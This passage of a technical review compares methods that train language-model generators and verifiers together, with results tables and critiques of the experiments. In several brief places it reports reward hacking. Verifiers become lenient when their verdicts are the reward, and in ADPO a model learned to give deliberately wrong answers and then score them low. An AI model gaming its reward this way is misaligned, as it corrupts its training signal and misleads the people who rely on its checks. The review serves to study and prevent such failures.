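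The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The first number in each pair is accuracy on single attempts, and the second is the share of problems the model got right at least once in 16 attempts.

| Benchmark | Verifier updated | Verifier frozen | No verifier or length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 20.1% / 39.0% | Lower than updated | 11.6% / 27.0% |
| AIME25 | 18.2% / 47.0% | 9.8% / 28.8% | 8.5% / 24.6% |
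| AMC | 53.7% / 80.8% | Lower than updated | 47.1% / 72.1% |
| MATH500 | 81.6% / 93.2% | Lower than updated | 75.6% / 86.7% |
| GPQA | 38.1% / 84.0% | Lower than updated | 36.1% / 75.0% |

Freezing the verifier lowered performance on all five benchmarks, although the paper gives the frozen run's scores only for AIME25. The frozen verifier was little better than no verifier on that benchmark. The model trained with it was also less likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts than it had been before training, when its chance was 31.6%.

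The verifier's error rate rose above 35% when the verifier was frozen and fell to a level that Li and colleagues call negligible when it was updated. But only about 70% of the training labels were correct by the end. If the researchers counted the verifier's errors against those labels, the low error rate would partly mean that the verifier agreed with the model's own mistakes. The paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

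The paper also doesn't explain how the verifier was frozen. If it was a saved copy, errors would have risen because the verifier couldn't adapt as the generator's answers changed. If only the verifier's own training was stopped, generator updates could still have changed the weights the two share, and the errors might have risen because those updates altered the verifier's judgments. Regrading a fixed set of answers at different points in training would distinguish these explanations by showing whether the verifier's judgments had changed.

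Neither run used ground-truth labels or a separate verifier, so this experiment can't show whether sharing weights helped. The frozen verifier had also never been trained to verify, so it was a weak check on the generator. Li and colleagues report no repeated seeds, and the updated run had additional training. The higher accuracy was measured against known benchmark answers that played no part in the reward, so a lenient verifier can't have inflated it.

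The paper also claims that TTRL-CoCoV can beat training on known answers. Across six benchmarks, its single attempts were right 42.5% of the time, compared with 45.6% for ordinary GRPO with known answers. After further training aimed at single attempts, TTRL-CoCoV led GRPO by an average of 2.5 points on the three benchmarks reported. GRPO didn't get a matching extra phase, so the comparison can't show that the model's own labels are as good as known answers.

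Pan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with CoVerRL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, also without known answers. In each pair of numbers, the first is accuracy on the first attempt, and the second is accuracy after the model checks and possibly revises its answer.

| Benchmark | Verifier updated | Verifier not updated |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.0% / 71.9% | 64.6% / 64.6% |
| AMC | 36.0% / 38.6% | 34.3% / 34.4% |
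| AIME24 | 9.8% / 10.6% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| GPQA | 32.9% / 33.6% | 29.1% / 29.3% |

Updating the verifier raised first-attempt accuracy by an average of 3.5 points. Revision added 1.8 points on average with the updated verifier, compared with almost nothing with the untrained one. The untrained verifier is again a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't include a run with a separate verifier.

Both results seem to conflict with those of Dash and colleagues, whose model collapsed when it trained on its own verdicts but held steady with a frozen judge. One likely reason is that the collapsed run used the verdicts as the reward, so a more lenient verifier meant more reward. In TTRL-CoCoV and CoVerRL, the generator is rewarded for matching a chosen answer, and the verdicts only help choose that answer or decide whether to use the problem. A verifier that accepted everything would mostly turn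 these methods back into ordinary majority voting, which is still a poor outcome but removes much of the incentive for leniency.

Updating the verifier can also backfire in these systems. Pan and colleagues, for example, saw a collapse when they used an earlier joint method.

### What OmniVerifier-M1 joins

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "decoupled" training works better than "joint" training, where the terms refer to two of the verifier's rewards. Both versions train only a verifier, so the result is not evidence against training a generator and verifier together.

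The verifier looks at an image and a prompt and decides whether they match. If they don't, it also draws a box around the error. It earns the location reward if the overlap between its box and the correct one is at least 60% of the total area the two boxes cover. Leaving aside a reward for correct formatting, the joint version uses

$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{verdict}} & \text{if the image matches the prompt}\\ R_{\text{verdict}}\times R_{\text{location}} & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

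On a mismatched image, the verifier is rewarded only if both its verdict and its box are right. The decoupled version trains verdicts on all the images and trains location separately, on a copy of each mismatched image. A single model still learns both tasks.

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage with a calculation about noise. Let $g$ be the gradient from one location example in decoupled training. In joint training, a wrong verdict replaces that gradient with zero. If the verdict is right with probability $p$, the variance becomes

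$$\operatorname{Var}(g_{\text{joint}})=p\operatorname{Var}(g)+p(1-p)\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2$$

Suppose the gradient has a mean of length 1 and a variance of 1, so the squared mean divided by the variance is 1. If half the verdicts are right, the squared mean falls to 0.25 and the variance to 0.75, which reduces the ratio to a third. The verifier then needs more examples to learn location equally well. This calculation leaves out the normalisation of rewards within groups, so it is only a rough guide to the training.

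The table below gives the results, with all scores out of 100. ViVerBench tests verdicts, RefCOCO tests finding objects in images, and the last two columns give the share of errors the verifier located in 200 synthetic and 200 real images.

| Model and training | ViVerBench | RefCOCO | Errors located, synthetic | Errors located, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B, before | 65.0 | 77.3 | 29.0 | 26.5 |
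| Joint rewards | 66.1 | 78.0 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| Decoupled rewards | 66.8 | 79.1 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before | 65.4 | 83.1 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Joint rewards | 67.1 | 84.7 | 66.5 | 60.5 |
| Decoupled rewards | 68.0 | 86.6 | 78.0 | 72.5 |

Decoupling helped a lot with locating errors and a little with verdicts. The extra copies also made each training batch 50% larger, which could have explained the gain, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison at equal batch sizes. Decoupling still led on ViVerBench by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

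OmniVerifier-M1's results suggest that multiplying a verifier's rewards can slow learning, at least when its verdicts are often wrong. This is relevant to DeepSeekMath-V2, which also multiplies its verifier's rewards, to discourage the verifier from inventing flaws. But OmniVerifier-M1's tests measure verdicts and error location separately, so they don't show whether a correct verdict depends on the error the verifier found.

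Zhang and colleagues also say that scoring boxes by rule prevents the reward hacking that can occur when another model judges written explanations. On ViVerBench, the two methods scored 66.1 and 66.2 with the smaller model and 67.1 and 67.0 with the larger one. Nobody checked the explanations with an external judge during training, so these scores don't show whether any exploitation occurred. The rule was much faster, taking 0.021 milliseconds per example instead of 20.2.

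ADPO's training is also "decoupled", but it does combine generation and verification. When Qiu and colleagues added the two rewards together, the model learned to give obviously wrong answers and score them very low, much like the empty programs that Singh and colleagues warn about. To fix this, they compute separate advantages for the answer and the score, and use each to change only the probabilities of the words in its own part of the output. On phone-navigation tasks, this raised the verifier's ranking accuracy (AUC) by 18.5 points. Both versions use one shared model, so the gain comes from assigning credit more carefully within it.
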